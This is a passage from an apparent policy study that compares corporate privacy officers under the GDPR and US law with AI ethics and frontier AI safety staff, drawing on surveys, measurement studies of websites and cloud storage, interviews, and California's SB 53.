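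The surveys are better evidence on questions where the profession has less to gain from the answer. In the 2024 report by Kanthasamy and colleagues, half of respondents complained that coworkers did not understand their privacy obligations, and 31 percent said the privacy function had no one at senior levels of the organisation. Privacy staff could use even these answers to argue for a larger budget, but the sample probably leaves out the weakest offices.

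### The DPO's independence in law and in practice

European law tries to guarantee the independence that an American CPO has to win from executives. But the guarantees in Articles 37 to 39 of the GDPR still let employers hire an outside contractor as data protection officer (DPO), share one officer among several companies in a group, or give the officer unrelated duties that take up most of the week. Employers can also dismiss a DPO for reasons unconnected with their data protection work. If an officer objects to the sale of customers' phone locations and loses the job in a reorganisation six months later, it may be hard to prove that the objection was the cause.

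Organisation charts do not always reflect the reporting rule. In 2018, where the DPO and the privacy leader were different people, 65 percent of DPOs reported to the privacy leader, and only 27 percent of DPOs had dedicated full-time staff (IAPP-EY, 2018). Five years later, 29 percent of respondents at organisations based in Europe said that their DPO reported to the chief executive, and 23 percent named the board. Respondents could apparently give more than one answer, so at most about half of these DPOs reported to either. An employer might still comply by letting a DPO whose boss is a middle manager take concerns straight to the board, though that right is worth less if the same manager decides the DPO's pay.

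IAPP-EY also claimed in 2023 that having a DPO greatly increases confidence in compliance. According to the text, 70 percent of respondents at organisations with a DPO were at least somewhat confident, compared with 30 percent at those without one. Those figures cannot be right, because 90 percent of all respondents were at least somewhat confident. The accompanying chart evidently shows that 70 percent of the confident respondents had a DPO, as did 53 percent of those with no confidence. On these numbers, about 92 percent of respondents with a DPO were confident, compared with about 85 percent of those without one. The difference is modest, and large organisations with more money for privacy are also more likely to have a DPO.

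Twenty-five European data protection authorities questioned DPOs and their employers in 2023, including about the officers' independence, and the European Data Protection Board published the results in January 2024. The authorities received more than 17,000 replies, far more than any IAPP survey has received. Most of the officers said that they had the skills they needed, that nobody told them how to do their job and that their employer usually consulted them. The Board was still concerned that some organisations had not appointed a DPO when required to, and that others gave the officer too few resources, conflicting duties or no direct line to top management.

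The campaign group noyb, which brings privacy complaints against companies, reported less favorable findings the same month in *GDPR: a culture of non-compliance?* (2024). Of the more than 1,000 data protection professionals it surveyed, about 74 percent said that an authority walking into an average company that handles personal data would find "relevant violations". Many also described pressure from colleagues, especially in sales and marketing, to limit compliance.

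Both results may be accurate. A DPO can be free from instructions and still be overruled, because the law makes the officer an adviser. The questions also differed. The authorities asked people about their own organisations, so an officer who reported a breach of the rules was telling the body that could punish the employer. Noyb asked about companies in general, so respondents could be frank without accusing anyone. But noyb's members want stronger enforcement, and frustrated officers may have been keener to take part. Neither survey can show how often a DPO's objection changed a product.

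### Departures from the large technology companies

The most visible losses have been at companies that once had some of the best-known privacy officers. Keith Enright, Google's last CPO, left in 2024, and the company did not replace him. That July, Bloomberg Law's *Privacy Chiefs Vanish From C-Suites as Data Threats Surge* (2024) reported that the role was starting to decline. A year later, Bloomberg Law reported that the role was disappearing at large companies such as Google and merging with AI work elsewhere, while pay stagnated.

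Peter Fleischer, Google's global privacy counsel for many years, was more pessimistic still. In *Hi Privacy Pro's*, Fleischer (2025) wrote that he could not remember a time when the profession had "felt more disempowered and disrespected than now". He said the most senior privacy leaders at Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Apple had all left that year or shortly before. In his account, his generation had argued for privacy inside their companies and worked with regulators to find solutions. He suspected that executives now preferred litigators, who could easily beat regulators that had few lawyers and engineers.

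Fleischer knew these people but declined to say why any of them had left. Their departures also do not show that the companies abolished the posts or ignored the successors. Four companies cannot represent the thousands that employ privacy staff. But these four process an enormous amount of personal data, and Bamberger and Mulligan had chosen their own sample on the theory that other firms copy the leaders.

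### What could explain the losses

Detailed rules may have made privacy work routine. This would support Bamberger and Mulligan's argument most directly, because a company that knows what to do has less need for a senior person to work it out. Much of the work does look routine. Kanthasamy and colleagues found that organisations handled an average of almost 5,000 privacy requests and reviews a year, and that 60 percent of these were requests from individuals about their own data. If each took half an hour, one or two employees could handle them all, and none would need access to the board.

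Bloomberg Law's *AI Boom Compels Corporate Privacy Chiefs to Reinvent Themselves* (2026) reports that companies have since automated some tasks. Automation was still limited in 2024, when half of organisations had fully automated the scanning of their websites for cookies but only 4 percent had fully automated privacy impact assessments, and 56 percent still did these assessments by hand. ISACA's figures fit the routine-work explanation somewhat better. Between 2025 and 2026 the median team shrank from eight to five, yet the share of respondents who considered their legal and compliance staff too small fell only from 38 to 37 percent. The remaining employees may have been able to cope, or different organisations may have responded.

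The timing does not fit this explanation well. Detailed state laws spread fastest in 2023 and 2024, when most privacy teams were stable or growing, and the GDPR had earlier led to promotions. Companies might first need an expert to build a programme that complies with new rules, then be able to do without that expert a few years later. That is plausible, but then neither growth nor decline shortly after a new law would count against the theory.

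Weaker federal enforcement could also have reduced officers' authority. In the 2024 survey, one in five respondents said their organisation had changed its approach to privacy because of enforcement or lawsuits against somebody else, so fewer cases would give officers fewer warnings to pass on. But Google lost its CPO and Bloomberg Law reported the wider decline before the president dismissed the FTC's Democratic commissioners in March 2025. The change at the FTC may have accelerated the losses but cannot have started them. If it did weaken officers, that would support Bamberger and Mulligan's argument about active regulators, but it would not show whether the law should be vague.

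Companies may have other reasons to keep their privacy staff. In the IAPP's summary of its 2025 survey, 87 percent of organisations named reputation as a motive for digital governance and 79 percent named consumers' expectations. Companies faced the same pressures after the DoubleClick scandal, and these can continue even when a regulator does little, as long as journalists and campaigners keep scrutinising what companies do.

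The share of respondents who counted AI governance among their organisation's top five privacy priorities rose from 20 percent in 2022 to 47 percent in 2024. By 2024, 69 percent of CPOs had taken on responsibility for it. Privacy departments were the most likely to have or expect extra AI duties, at 57 percent, followed by legal departments at 55 percent, according to a summary by the IAPP (2025).

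Privacy officers' added responsibility for AI could fit the theory that influence goes to whoever manages an organisation's uncertainty, since they would have gained a less settled subject just as their old one became predictable. Executives may equally have wanted to deploy AI quickly and given an existing department more work without more power. Respondents' job descriptions fit both accounts. The theory would gain support only if officers had more say over AI products where the law was unclear than where it was specific.

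Companies might also have dropped the title but kept the authority that went with it. Bloomberg Law compares CPOs with chief knowledge officers, who appeared in the 1990s and were gone within a decade. If a "head of digital governance" has the same staff, access to the board and ability to delay a launch as a CPO had, the loss of the old title is not evidence about vague law. People who still hold the title are well paid, with an average base salary of $280,000 according to the IAPP's *Salary and Jobs Report 2025–26* (2025).

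Researchers could distinguish these explanations by following the same companies from before the GDPR until now, whether or not they kept a privacy office. They would need each company's organisation charts, its privacy budget and, most importantly, a record of which products privacy staff objected to and how executives responded. If routine work was the cause, officers should have lost the most authority where new law answered the most questions, even in countries with active regulators. If weaker enforcement was the cause, the losses should have begun after regulators became less active and should be smaller at companies that still face European fines. If companies shifted resources to AI, their total spending on privacy and AI governance should be roughly unchanged. If only job titles changed, objections should also succeed as often as before.

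American states' privacy laws took effect at different times, which allows a partial test. When one state's law took effect, a regional retailer with customers only in that state came under new rules, while a similar retailer elsewhere did not. If the first retailer's privacy officer then lost influence over products and the second's did not, that would be better evidence for Bamberger and Mulligan than any change in the national averages. The test is limited because few retailers of that size have a senior privacy officer, and the largest technology companies have customers in every state.

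## Measured corporate behaviour after the GDPR

Since the GDPR took effect in May 2018, computer scientists have scanned websites, and economists have studied app stores and cloud-computing records, to find out whether companies changed what they do with personal data. Job titles, budgets and survey answers cannot show this. The studies help to show whether a privacy law can improve companies' behaviour, but they are a poor test of whether vague law works better than detailed law, because the GDPR contains both.

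### Open and specific duties in one law

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) lists the main duties that made personal data more expensive to keep. The table sorts them by how much discretion each one leaves to the company, which is partly a matter of opinion.

| Duty | Article | What the company has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a record of data processing | 30 | Little |
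| Report a breach within 72 hours | 33 | Whether the breach is risky enough to report |
| Answer requests to correct, delete or transfer data | 14–21 | Little in most cases |
| Appoint a DPO | 37 | Whether its use of data is on a "large scale" |
| Assess risky projects in advance | 35 | Which projects are risky, and what to change |
| Take "appropriate" security measures | 32 | Almost everything |
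| Build data protection into products | 25 | Almost everything |

Because these duties took effect together, a later change in companies' behaviour could come from any of them. Some changes are easier to trace to one duty than others. A website that adds a privacy policy is probably responding to Article 13, which lists what companies must tell people. The amount of data a company keeps, by contrast, depends on many decisions that no article spells out.

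### Notices, consent and tracking on websites

*We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies* (Degeling, Utz and colleagues, 2018) tracked the 500 most popular websites in each of the 28 EU member states, more than 6,500 sites in all, until October 2018. The share of sites with a cookie notice rose from 46.1 percent in January to 62.1 percent, and the share with a privacy policy rose by about five percentage points to 84.5 percent. Half of the sites updated their policies in May 2018, just before the deadline, although they had two years to prepare.

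The websites that Degeling and colleagues compared before and after the GDPR tracked their visitors about as much as before. Only 147, roughly 2 percent, stopped using tracking libraries, which are pieces of other companies' code that record what visitors do. Another 37 began asking for explicit consent before switching the trackers on. The study had no comparison group outside Europe. If tracking was increasing elsewhere, the law may have held it back in Europe without producing a visible fall.

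Scanning programs can also make a law look more effective than it was. *The Internet with Privacy Policies* (2021), a study of web measurement, points out that a program that never clicks "accept" misses any tracker that loads only after the visitor consents. Tracking then appears to fall when the site has only added a consent pop-up. This cannot explain Degeling and colleagues' result, because they found no fall in tracking.

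The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, but it leaves companies to design the request, and many bought a ready-made pop-up. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020) studied the pop-ups of the five leading suppliers on the 10,000 most popular websites in Britain and found that few met the minimum legal conditions for consent. A company that installs a standard pop-up can respond to an open-ended duty with little judgment from its own privacy officer. In their explanation, Bamberger and Mulligan assume that companies will usually turn to the officer instead.

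Soe, Nordberg and colleagues (2020), in *Circumvention by design*, manually checked 300 consent notices from news outlets for dark patterns, which are designs that trick or steer people into a choice. *Cookiescanner* (2023) reports their finding that 43 percent of the notices put obstacles in people's way and 45.3 percent manipulated the display, for example by highlighting one button and hiding another. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review of research on the law's effects, reports that 297 of the 300 sites had at least one dark pattern. It also describes experiments with more than 80,000 users in which highlighting and preselected options had a relatively strong influence on people's choices.

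These notices are a good example of symbolic compliance. A pop-up that makes refusal difficult gives the company a record of consent to show a regulator, while the tracking continues. Regulators have sometimes been less accommodating than the judges in Edelman's history. *Cookiescanner* mentions a €150 million fine against Google over a choice that visitors could see only after clicking through the first layer of its notice.

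Websites dropped some of the outside vendors that supply them with advertising, audience measurement and other services. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, recorded the vendors on more than 27,000 leading websites around the world. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the sites' use of vendors fell by 15 percent for people in the EU. The drop was so sudden that it is hard to attribute to anything else, but it did not last, according to the literature review in Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*.

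The websites were more likely to keep the largest vendors, so the vendor market became 17 percent more concentrated, mainly among vendors that use personal data. Fewer companies may have received each person's browsing history, but those that did were often the ones that already held the most data.

Newer research is somewhat more favourable to the law. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Demirer and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, one by Lefrere and colleagues and one by Miller and colleagues, as finding that the GDPR reduced the use of tracking tools. Even so, the evidence that websites became more open about tracking is much stronger than the evidence that they tracked less.

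### How much data companies stored

Visitors to a company's website cannot see most of what it does with data. Demirer and colleagues obtained records from one of the largest cloud-computing providers showing how much data each customer stored and how much computing it did every month. They used difference-in-differences to compare the storage of 16,281 companies in the EU with that of 16,409 in the United States.

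Suppose a European company stored 100 terabytes of data before the GDPR and 116 terabytes two years later. The law could still have reduced its storage, because the company might have stored even more without it. To measure the effect, a researcher has to estimate how much the company would have stored without the law, which nobody can observe directly.

Suppose a similar American company outside the GDPR's reach also began with 100 terabytes and ended with 150. If the European company would have grown at the same rate without the GDPR, it would have reached 150 terabytes too. It reached only 116, so the estimated effect of the GDPR is a reduction of about 23 percent.

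The companies do not have to start at the same size, because the method compares how fast they grow. Demirer and colleagues measured proportional growth with natural logarithms:

effect = (log EU after − log EU before) − (log US after − log US before)

For the two companies in the example, this gives

effect = 0.148 − 0.405 = −0.257

The terabyte figures are invented, but −0.257 is the estimate Demirer and colleagues obtained for the second year after the GDPR. They describe it as a fall of 25.7 percent. Reading a change in logarithms as a percentage is a common shortcut, but it overstates a fall of this size. The exact equivalent is 22.7 percent, with a range of about 19 to 26 percent after allowing for sampling error. The estimate for the first year was −0.129, a fall of about 12 percent.

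In the full calculation, the researchers allowed storage to grow at different rates in different industries and among heavier and lighter users of the cloud. A European software company with modest storage needs was therefore compared mainly with American software companies with similar needs. The researchers ended the comparison in March 2020, before the pandemic could distort it.

The method assumes that European and American storage would have grown at the same rate without the GDPR, an assumption economists call parallel trends. Nobody can prove this, but the two groups had been growing at similar rates before the law took effect. The gap opened only afterwards, and it widened over the next two years.

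Demirer and colleagues found similar results among companies that used only this provider and among start-ups, which seldom have their own servers. This suggests that European companies had not moved their data to another provider or to their own machines. European cloud prices did not rise relative to American ones, so a price increase cannot explain the gap either. Companies that did not use the provider's web services also cut back, so the effect was not confined to websites and their cookies.

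This is the best evidence that the GDPR led companies to keep less data than they otherwise would have. But the records contain only quantities, so they don't distinguish customers' phone locations from a factory's temperature readings. Computing also fell by about 14 percent relative to American companies, which suggests that companies did more than delete unused files.

Manufacturers reduced their storage the most, by about a third, compared with 22 percent for software companies and 16 percent for other services. Demirer and colleagues suggest this was partly because manufacturers had less sophisticated data systems and found it simplest to comply by using less data. If so, some of the largest reductions came from companies with little expertise. A skilled privacy officer might have shown them how to keep more data lawfully, as the adviser in the model of uncertain standards showed a firm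 how much less care it could take.

The study also provides a weak test of whether active regulators matter. In countries where companies considered the regulator relatively strict, storage fell by about 24 percent, compared with 19 percent elsewhere. Bamberger and Mulligan would expect a difference in this direction, but it could easily be due to chance. The measure of strictness came from a survey published in 2008, ten years before the GDPR took effect.

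Demirer and colleagues left out companies that used data centres on both sides of the Atlantic, because the GDPR covered only part of their data. This makes the comparison cleaner, but it excludes most of the multinationals that employ the best-known privacy officers.

### Costs for small companies

Some developers responded to the GDPR by withdrawing their products. Janßen and colleagues tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47.2 percent. The remaining apps became less intrusive, though this partly continued an earlier trend. The researchers had trouble finding a comparison group because the GDPR covers apps that process Europeans' data wherever the developer is based.

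Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, argued that Google had removed many of the missing apps itself. In 2018 the company carried out its first large purge of outdated apps, and the Play Store lost more than 116,000 apps on a single day in March, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, whose developers also had to obey the GDPR but were unaffected by Google's purge, had no comparable drop. If the law had driven out a third of the apps in Google's store, it should have driven out many in Apple's too.

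Kollnig and Binns accepted that the GDPR might have made some apps unviable, but their objection is strong enough that the loss of a third of all apps should not count as an effect of the law.

Developers' own accounts are better evidence that some of them gave up on apps because of the GDPR. In October 2019, Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 app developers in Germany. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. These figures may be too low, since developers who had left the business could not answer.

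More than a third of the developers said they did not know enough about the regulation's details. One had withdrawn several small apps to reduce risk, blaming the "uncertain as well as non-transparent legal situation". In the model of uncertain standards, a firm chooses only how much care to take, but a small developer who cannot afford advice can also leave the market. That protects people's data, but they lose an app they may have wanted.

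The cost was modest for most companies. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the GDPR raised the cost of using data by 22 percent on average, but raised total production costs by only 0.08 percent in manufacturing and 0.62 percent in software. The cost of data rose less for larger companies. A DPO's salary may be much the same however much data a company holds, so it is a larger burden for a small company.

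Small companies also had some reason to fear the regulator. Demirer and colleagues collected 1,730 publicly reported GDPR fines, the largest of which was Meta's €1.2 billion. A quarter were under €2,000, and restaurants were among those fined. This enforcement was broader than the FTC attempted, but a fine under €2,000 is less than a month's cost of employing a privacy specialist.

### No measure of the privacy officer's effect

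None of these studies connects a company's behaviour to the presence or rank of its DPO. Demirer and colleagues treat the officer only as a cost, as did the app developers in Germany who mentioned one. A scan of a website cannot show who advised the company behind it. A company that reduced its storage may have followed its DPO's advice, or an IT manager may have deleted old files after reading about the fines. The reduction is therefore evidence that regulation can change what companies do, but not that it did so through officers' authority.

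Germany's 2019 reform would allow a direct test of whether having a DPO affects how much data a company stores. Companies with 10 to 19 people processing personal data could now do without a DPO, while slightly larger ones generally could not. Researchers could compare the two groups' data storage before and after the reform, just as Demirer and colleagues compared Europe with the United States. Many of the smaller companies probably kept their DPOs, which would make an effect harder to detect, and the pandemic that soon followed could also complicate the comparison. But both groups had the same open-ended duties, so comparing them could help separate the DPO's effect from that of the law, which a comparison of countries cannot do.

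### Proposals to simplify the GDPR

The European Commission proposed a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and estimated that it would save businesses up to €5 billion by 2029. Rijo (2026) sets out the main changes to the GDPR in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*. Companies would have to tell the regulator about a breach only if it was likely to pose a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. They could refuse abusive requests to see personal data, or charge for answering them. They would also have to explain less to people when the relationship was already clear.

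The member states' position of October 2026 keeps some of this. It would make "unfounded or excessive" requests simpler to deal with, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). The Commission also wanted companies to report incidents through a single European portal, but member states prefer one in each country, as White reported.

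Negotiations on the final text cannot start until the European Parliament agrees its position. The campaign group noyb analysed more than 1,000 proposed amendments on privacy for its *Ranking* of the Parliament's members. In December, the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that the Parliament had paused its talks because its largest political group, the EPP, was divided.

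A separate measure that has moved faster would free companies with fewer than 1,000 employees from keeping a full record of their data processing, except for high-risk activities. Members of the Parliament voted for it in November 2026, according to Le Monde Informatique's *RGPD* (2026).

Most of these changes would loosen the GDPR's more specific duties and leave the duty to take "appropriate" measures in place. If Bamberger and Mulligan are right, privacy officers should lose some paperwork but little authority, because the remaining questions require judgment.

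However, the specific duties also give outsiders information. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026), an article on a study by the European Trade Union Institute, notes that Uber drivers have used their right to see their data to defend their rights at work. The study concluded that the Digital Omnibus would weaken the data rights of all workers in the EU. The Commission had not carried out a full impact assessment. If workers, campaigners and regulators learn less about what companies do with data, executives will find an open-ended duty easier to ignore, and a privacy officer will have fewer complaints and breaches to warn them about.

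## Interviews with AI ethics and responsible-AI staff

A privacy officer can warn executives about complaints and fines because privacy law gives both some force. The first people technology companies employed to work on the ethics of AI had much less law to cite. They dealt with problems such as a hiring program that ranks women below equally qualified men, or a face recognition system that makes more mistakes with some racial groups than others. Companies call this work AI ethics, data ethics or responsible AI. It is separate from frontier AI safety teams' work, which is to assess the risk that the most capable models will cause severe harm.

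Four groups of researchers interviewed AI ethics staff between 2017 and about 2022, when most of the jobs were new. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, studied the "ethics owners" at large companies with offices in California. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, examined what helped or hindered AI ethics staff inside their organisations. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, asked whether companies did what their published principles promised. Hirsch, Bartley and colleagues (2024), in *Business Data Ethics*, asked why companies managed ethical risks when no law required it.

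| Study | People interviewed | When | Other evidence | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hirsch and colleagues | 23 managers and outside advisers | 2017–2019 | Survey with 51 responses | Companies acted mostly for strategic reasons, such as reputation and expected regulation |
| Metcalf and colleagues | 17, mostly team leaders | By mid-2019 | Fieldwork and documents | Companies fitted ethics into their usual ways of doing business |
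| Rakova and colleagues | 26 at 19 organisations | Late 2019 | Conference workshop | Most organisations acted only under outside pressure |
| Ali and colleagues | 25, including four who did not work on ethics | About 2022 | About 40 hours at talks and other events | Staff had to rely on persuasion because they lacked authority |

The samples are small, and the researchers recruited them largely through contacts and referrals. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people, and many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Hirsch and colleagues sent their survey through trade associations and industry-funded think tanks, and they acknowledge that their sample probably makes companies look better than a random one would have.

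### Who could delay a launch

Suppose an ethics researcher discovers, two weeks before release, that a tool for ranking job applicants gives women lower scores. Fixing it may require new data and another month of work. The staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed generally could not order a product team to do this. Product managers controlled the time and budget, and senior executives had set the launch date with investors in mind. Most product teams were friendly and agreed that fairness mattered, but said they had to get the product out. One former ethics worker recalled that sometimes no vice president would support the team if it meant getting in the way of a launch.

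The staff had more success when a team consulted them at the design stage, as Bamberger and Mulligan's privacy officers also found. But teams often came to them after training the model. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to find a serious problem just before a launch. He thought he would then have to become a whistleblower, with nothing to protect him.

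Some staff learned to avoid the words "fairness" and "ethics" and instead offered to help engineers make a better product. This approach is sensible when bias also makes the product worse, but it is less useful when a biased product, such as a hiring tool, sells as well as a fair one would.

Hirsch and colleagues found that some companies' data ethics committees could stop a project, while others could only make recommendations. A third of survey respondents said their company used a committee or similar body for formal review. Even a team with influence could miss problems. One interviewee, who belonged to a group of 12 people responsible for 2,000 deployments around the world, worried about what the group was failing to catch.

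When Rakova and colleagues presented their early results at a machine learning conference, they asked 13 groups of participants what would help. Several groups wanted employees, oversight committees and board members to have a veto over AI systems that no one could overrule. This suggests that they did not think persuasion was enough, though support for a veto is unsurprising among people who chose to attend an event on responsible AI.

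### Reporting lines and reorganisations

Many ethics and responsible-AI staff had no settled place in their companies. Metcalf and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about whether ethics staff should report to an executive with a mainly internal role, such as the chief technology officer, or to one who also dealt with people outside the company, such as the chief executive or the top lawyer. Rakova and colleagues studied 26 people, of whom 14 worked only on responsible AI and 11 volunteered on top of their official jobs. Some volunteers could not work out how to mention this work in their performance reviews.

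Reorganisations made this worse. An intern told Ali and colleagues that his team had three bosses during his three months at a large technology company. He could not find out what earlier staff had tried. A reorganisation can also undo months of work for people without formal authority, because their influence depends on knowing which manager will listen. An ethics researcher whose boss leaves has to build new relationships, whereas a German DPO in the same position still has a legal right to reach top management.

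Other companies gave the ethics job to someone who already had standing in the company. In Hirsch and colleagues' survey, 32 percent of respondents said a privacy officer had primary responsibility for the ethical risks of data analytics, another 32 percent named a legal or compliance executive, and only 14 percent named a data ethics officer. One privacy manager said the privacy team had become "the de facto ethics team" because colleagues brought it questions that went far beyond privacy.

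The two groups therefore overlap, and some AI ethics work began with whatever authority the CPO had already won. One officer who moved from privacy to data ethics said the chief executive had told her, "I want compliance out of your title." She found that managers who had treated privacy as a formality listened when she talked about customers' trust. Her account resembles the rise that Bamberger and Mulligan's officers described and, like theirs, is a report of her own success.

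The seniority of the people interviewed may explain much of the difference between the studies. Hirsch and colleagues sought out senior managers at companies that had invested in data ethics, and heard about committees and new job titles. Ali and colleagues also spoke to interns, doctoral students and engineers, who described begging for time. Bamberger and Mulligan had interviewed only acknowledged privacy leaders, and a junior privacy analyst in 2008 might have described much the same problems as an AI ethics researcher in 2022.

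### Press attention and expected regulation

Nearly all the ethics owners Metcalf and colleagues interviewed gave outside pressure as a main reason their jobs existed. A series of scandals had embarrassed the industry, including the use of Facebook data by the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. In Rakova and colleagues' interviews, the most common reason companies acted was disastrous press coverage. Some staff raised the threat of investigative reporting in meetings by asking, "What if ProPublica found out about ...?"

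The survey by Hirsch and colleagues had a similar result. More than three quarters of companies in industries that had faced media criticism over data ethics had a policy for managing the risks, compared with 40 percent of those in other industries. But only 31 companies answered the question about policies, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Fear of bad press helped staff argue for investigating a problem but gave them no say over the next product. It also directed attention to mistakes that had already made the news. Metcalf and colleagues found that companies studied each other's public disasters but rarely told each other about products they had decided not to launch, so a company might never learn how a competitor had prevented other scandals.

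Expected regulation also helped. Hirsch and colleagues' interviewees thought that laws on AI and advanced data analysis were coming. Some companies prepared in the hope of making new laws unnecessary, some to influence their content, and others to comply more cheaply than their competitors. A company that wants to comply cheaply has reason to change its products early. One that mainly wants to discourage legislators needs a programme that legislators can see, and may lose interest in it if they turn to something else. Peter Swire recalled that this happened to much of the industry's self-regulation on privacy after September 2001.

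A consultant told Hirsch and colleagues that many companies left data unused because their managers could not agree on whether using it was acceptable, and that a formal process let them go ahead. This gave companies another reason to want ethical advice. Like the adviser in the economic model, some data ethics officers may have gained influence by showing their company how much it could safely do.

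### What privacy officers had that AI ethics staff lacked

Rakova and colleagues cite Bamberger and Mulligan's argument that ambiguous regulation gives internal experts autonomy and power. Some of their own interviewees enjoyed the autonomy, and most of those with official responsible-AI roles said they benefited from shaping the job themselves. One of Metcalf and colleagues' informants found that a lack of regulation made ethics work logistically easier.

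A social scientist who had worked at two large technology companies told Ali and colleagues that it was difficult to argue that the company had to do anything in particular, because neither the law nor the research was clear. "It's hard to get buy-in when you don't have that clarity," she said. Engineers who received a tool for measuring fairness asked whether a score of 80 or 85 percent would be enough, and often nobody could tell them. This uncertainty should have made experts valuable, but they could not resolve it either.

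Privacy officers could point to a recognised legal duty, based on Section 5 and a growing series of settlements. Section 5 could in principle cover harmful uses of AI too, and Hirsch and colleagues note that the FTC had suggested it might use its power over unfair practices against algorithms that harmed racial minorities. But that suggestion is much less useful to staff in a meeting than a competitor's 20-year consent order. The interviews therefore count against the idea that unclear law is enough to empower insiders, but they are a poor test of Bamberger and Mulligan's full argument, which also requires an active regulator.

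Privacy officers could compare practices through their professional association, the IAPP. AI ethics staff had conferences and workshops, some of them private, but Metcalf and colleagues found that they lacked the established practices and measures of success that legal and security staff could rely on. The IAPP has since created an AI Governance Center, so the privacy profession may end up providing AI ethics with a professional association as well as some of its staff.

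**Outside complainants.** Campaigners could ask the FTC to investigate a company's privacy practices, and sometimes it did. Critics of AI relied more on publicity. In the Gender Shades project, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial face recognition systems for bias and published the companies' reactions along with the results. Rakova and colleagues say such audits created momentum inside companies and, in some cases, led to changes in products. Metcalf and colleagues conclude from the same project that companies don't act on biases their own researchers find until somebody outside exposes them. Gebru later worked at Google, and many of Ali and colleagues' interviewees cited her much-publicised departure as evidence of the risk that ethics staff took, especially those from marginalised groups.

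AI ethics staff thus had the support of press attention and outside critics, but little enforcement. Companies responded by creating ethics jobs, but often withheld the authority needed to do them. If the comparison with privacy is fair, public criticism can get an advocate hired, but the advocate needs more than that to win arguments inside the company.

### What has changed since

Responsible-AI jobs have become more formal. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, published between 2019 and August 2025. In the early studies, an individual enthusiast often tested a system for bias on their own initiative. Since 2023, researchers have more often found specialised jobs, standard tests and required documents. Some companies count good documentation towards an employee's performance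 targets. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they thought their field had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

Support from management has not kept up with practitioners' formal responsibilities. More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies gave responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. Staff still described small teams, short deadlines and resistance from executives when their advice would cost money or delay a launch. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) also notes that many practitioners now have a formal duty to consider these issues, and that earlier research often found resistance from leadership.

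The few studies of finance, healthcare and human resources are particularly discouraging. Laws on privacy and discrimination already covered these fields, and companies often formally required fairness testing. But Deng and colleagues report that the companies rarely provided systematic support for it or assigned people who knew how to do it. This looks like the symbolic compliance that Lauren Edelman described in her research on discrimination law, which was one of the areas of law that applied here.

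Deng and colleagues call compliance with existing and expected regulation a powerful way to secure investment in responsible AI. Staff cite the GDPR, sector-specific rules and the European Union's AI Act to persuade colleagues, which works especially well in companies that already have strong legal and compliance departments. Customer demand also helps. The review supports the view that law strengthens internal advocates, but it does not show whether broad legal standards or detailed rules do this better, because it does not separate the two.

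The figure of 120 papers doesn't measure how many companies neglect the work. Most of the studies were interviews, typically with a few dozen people, and only two used controlled experiments. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so they have good access to the field and a personal stake in it. Like the research on privacy officers, these studies describe what staff experienced and seldom measure whether products became less harmful.

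Some of these findings probably apply to frontier AI safety teams. Launch deadlines, product budgets and frequent reorganisations are common at technology companies, and they would hamper anyone who had to ask a product manager for more time. The findings on press attention are harder to apply, because an outsider can test a hiring tool for bias and publish the result, whereas a safety team may be warning about a disaster that has never happened. The finding that companies lacked a clear legal duty applies least, because the four early studies describe the law before 2023 and concern different harms.

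## Frontier AI safety teams compared with privacy officers

Frontier AI safety teams can now cite several statutes, most of them passed since 2024, whereas AI ethics staff had almost no law to cite. Safety teams test their company's most capable models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon, and design safeguards. The lesson from privacy applies to them only if their employers fear the law, are unsure what it requires and need the safety team's judgment to find out.

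### What the law requires of frontier developers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law's heaviest duties fall on companies that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human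 oversight, or evades control.

The framework has to cover ten subjects, including how the company sets its danger thresholds, uses outside assessors and reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model. The law does not specify how high a threshold should be or which safeguards are adequate, so it works mostly as a vague mandate, even though a company can tick off the ten headings. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each failure to follow the framework, which binds the company to what it writes. The FTC similarly treated privacy policies as enforceable promises, which gave companies' lawyers a reason to promise little.

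The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that New York's original bill counted a harm only if it was a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. SB 53 has no such condition, so it covers more risks.

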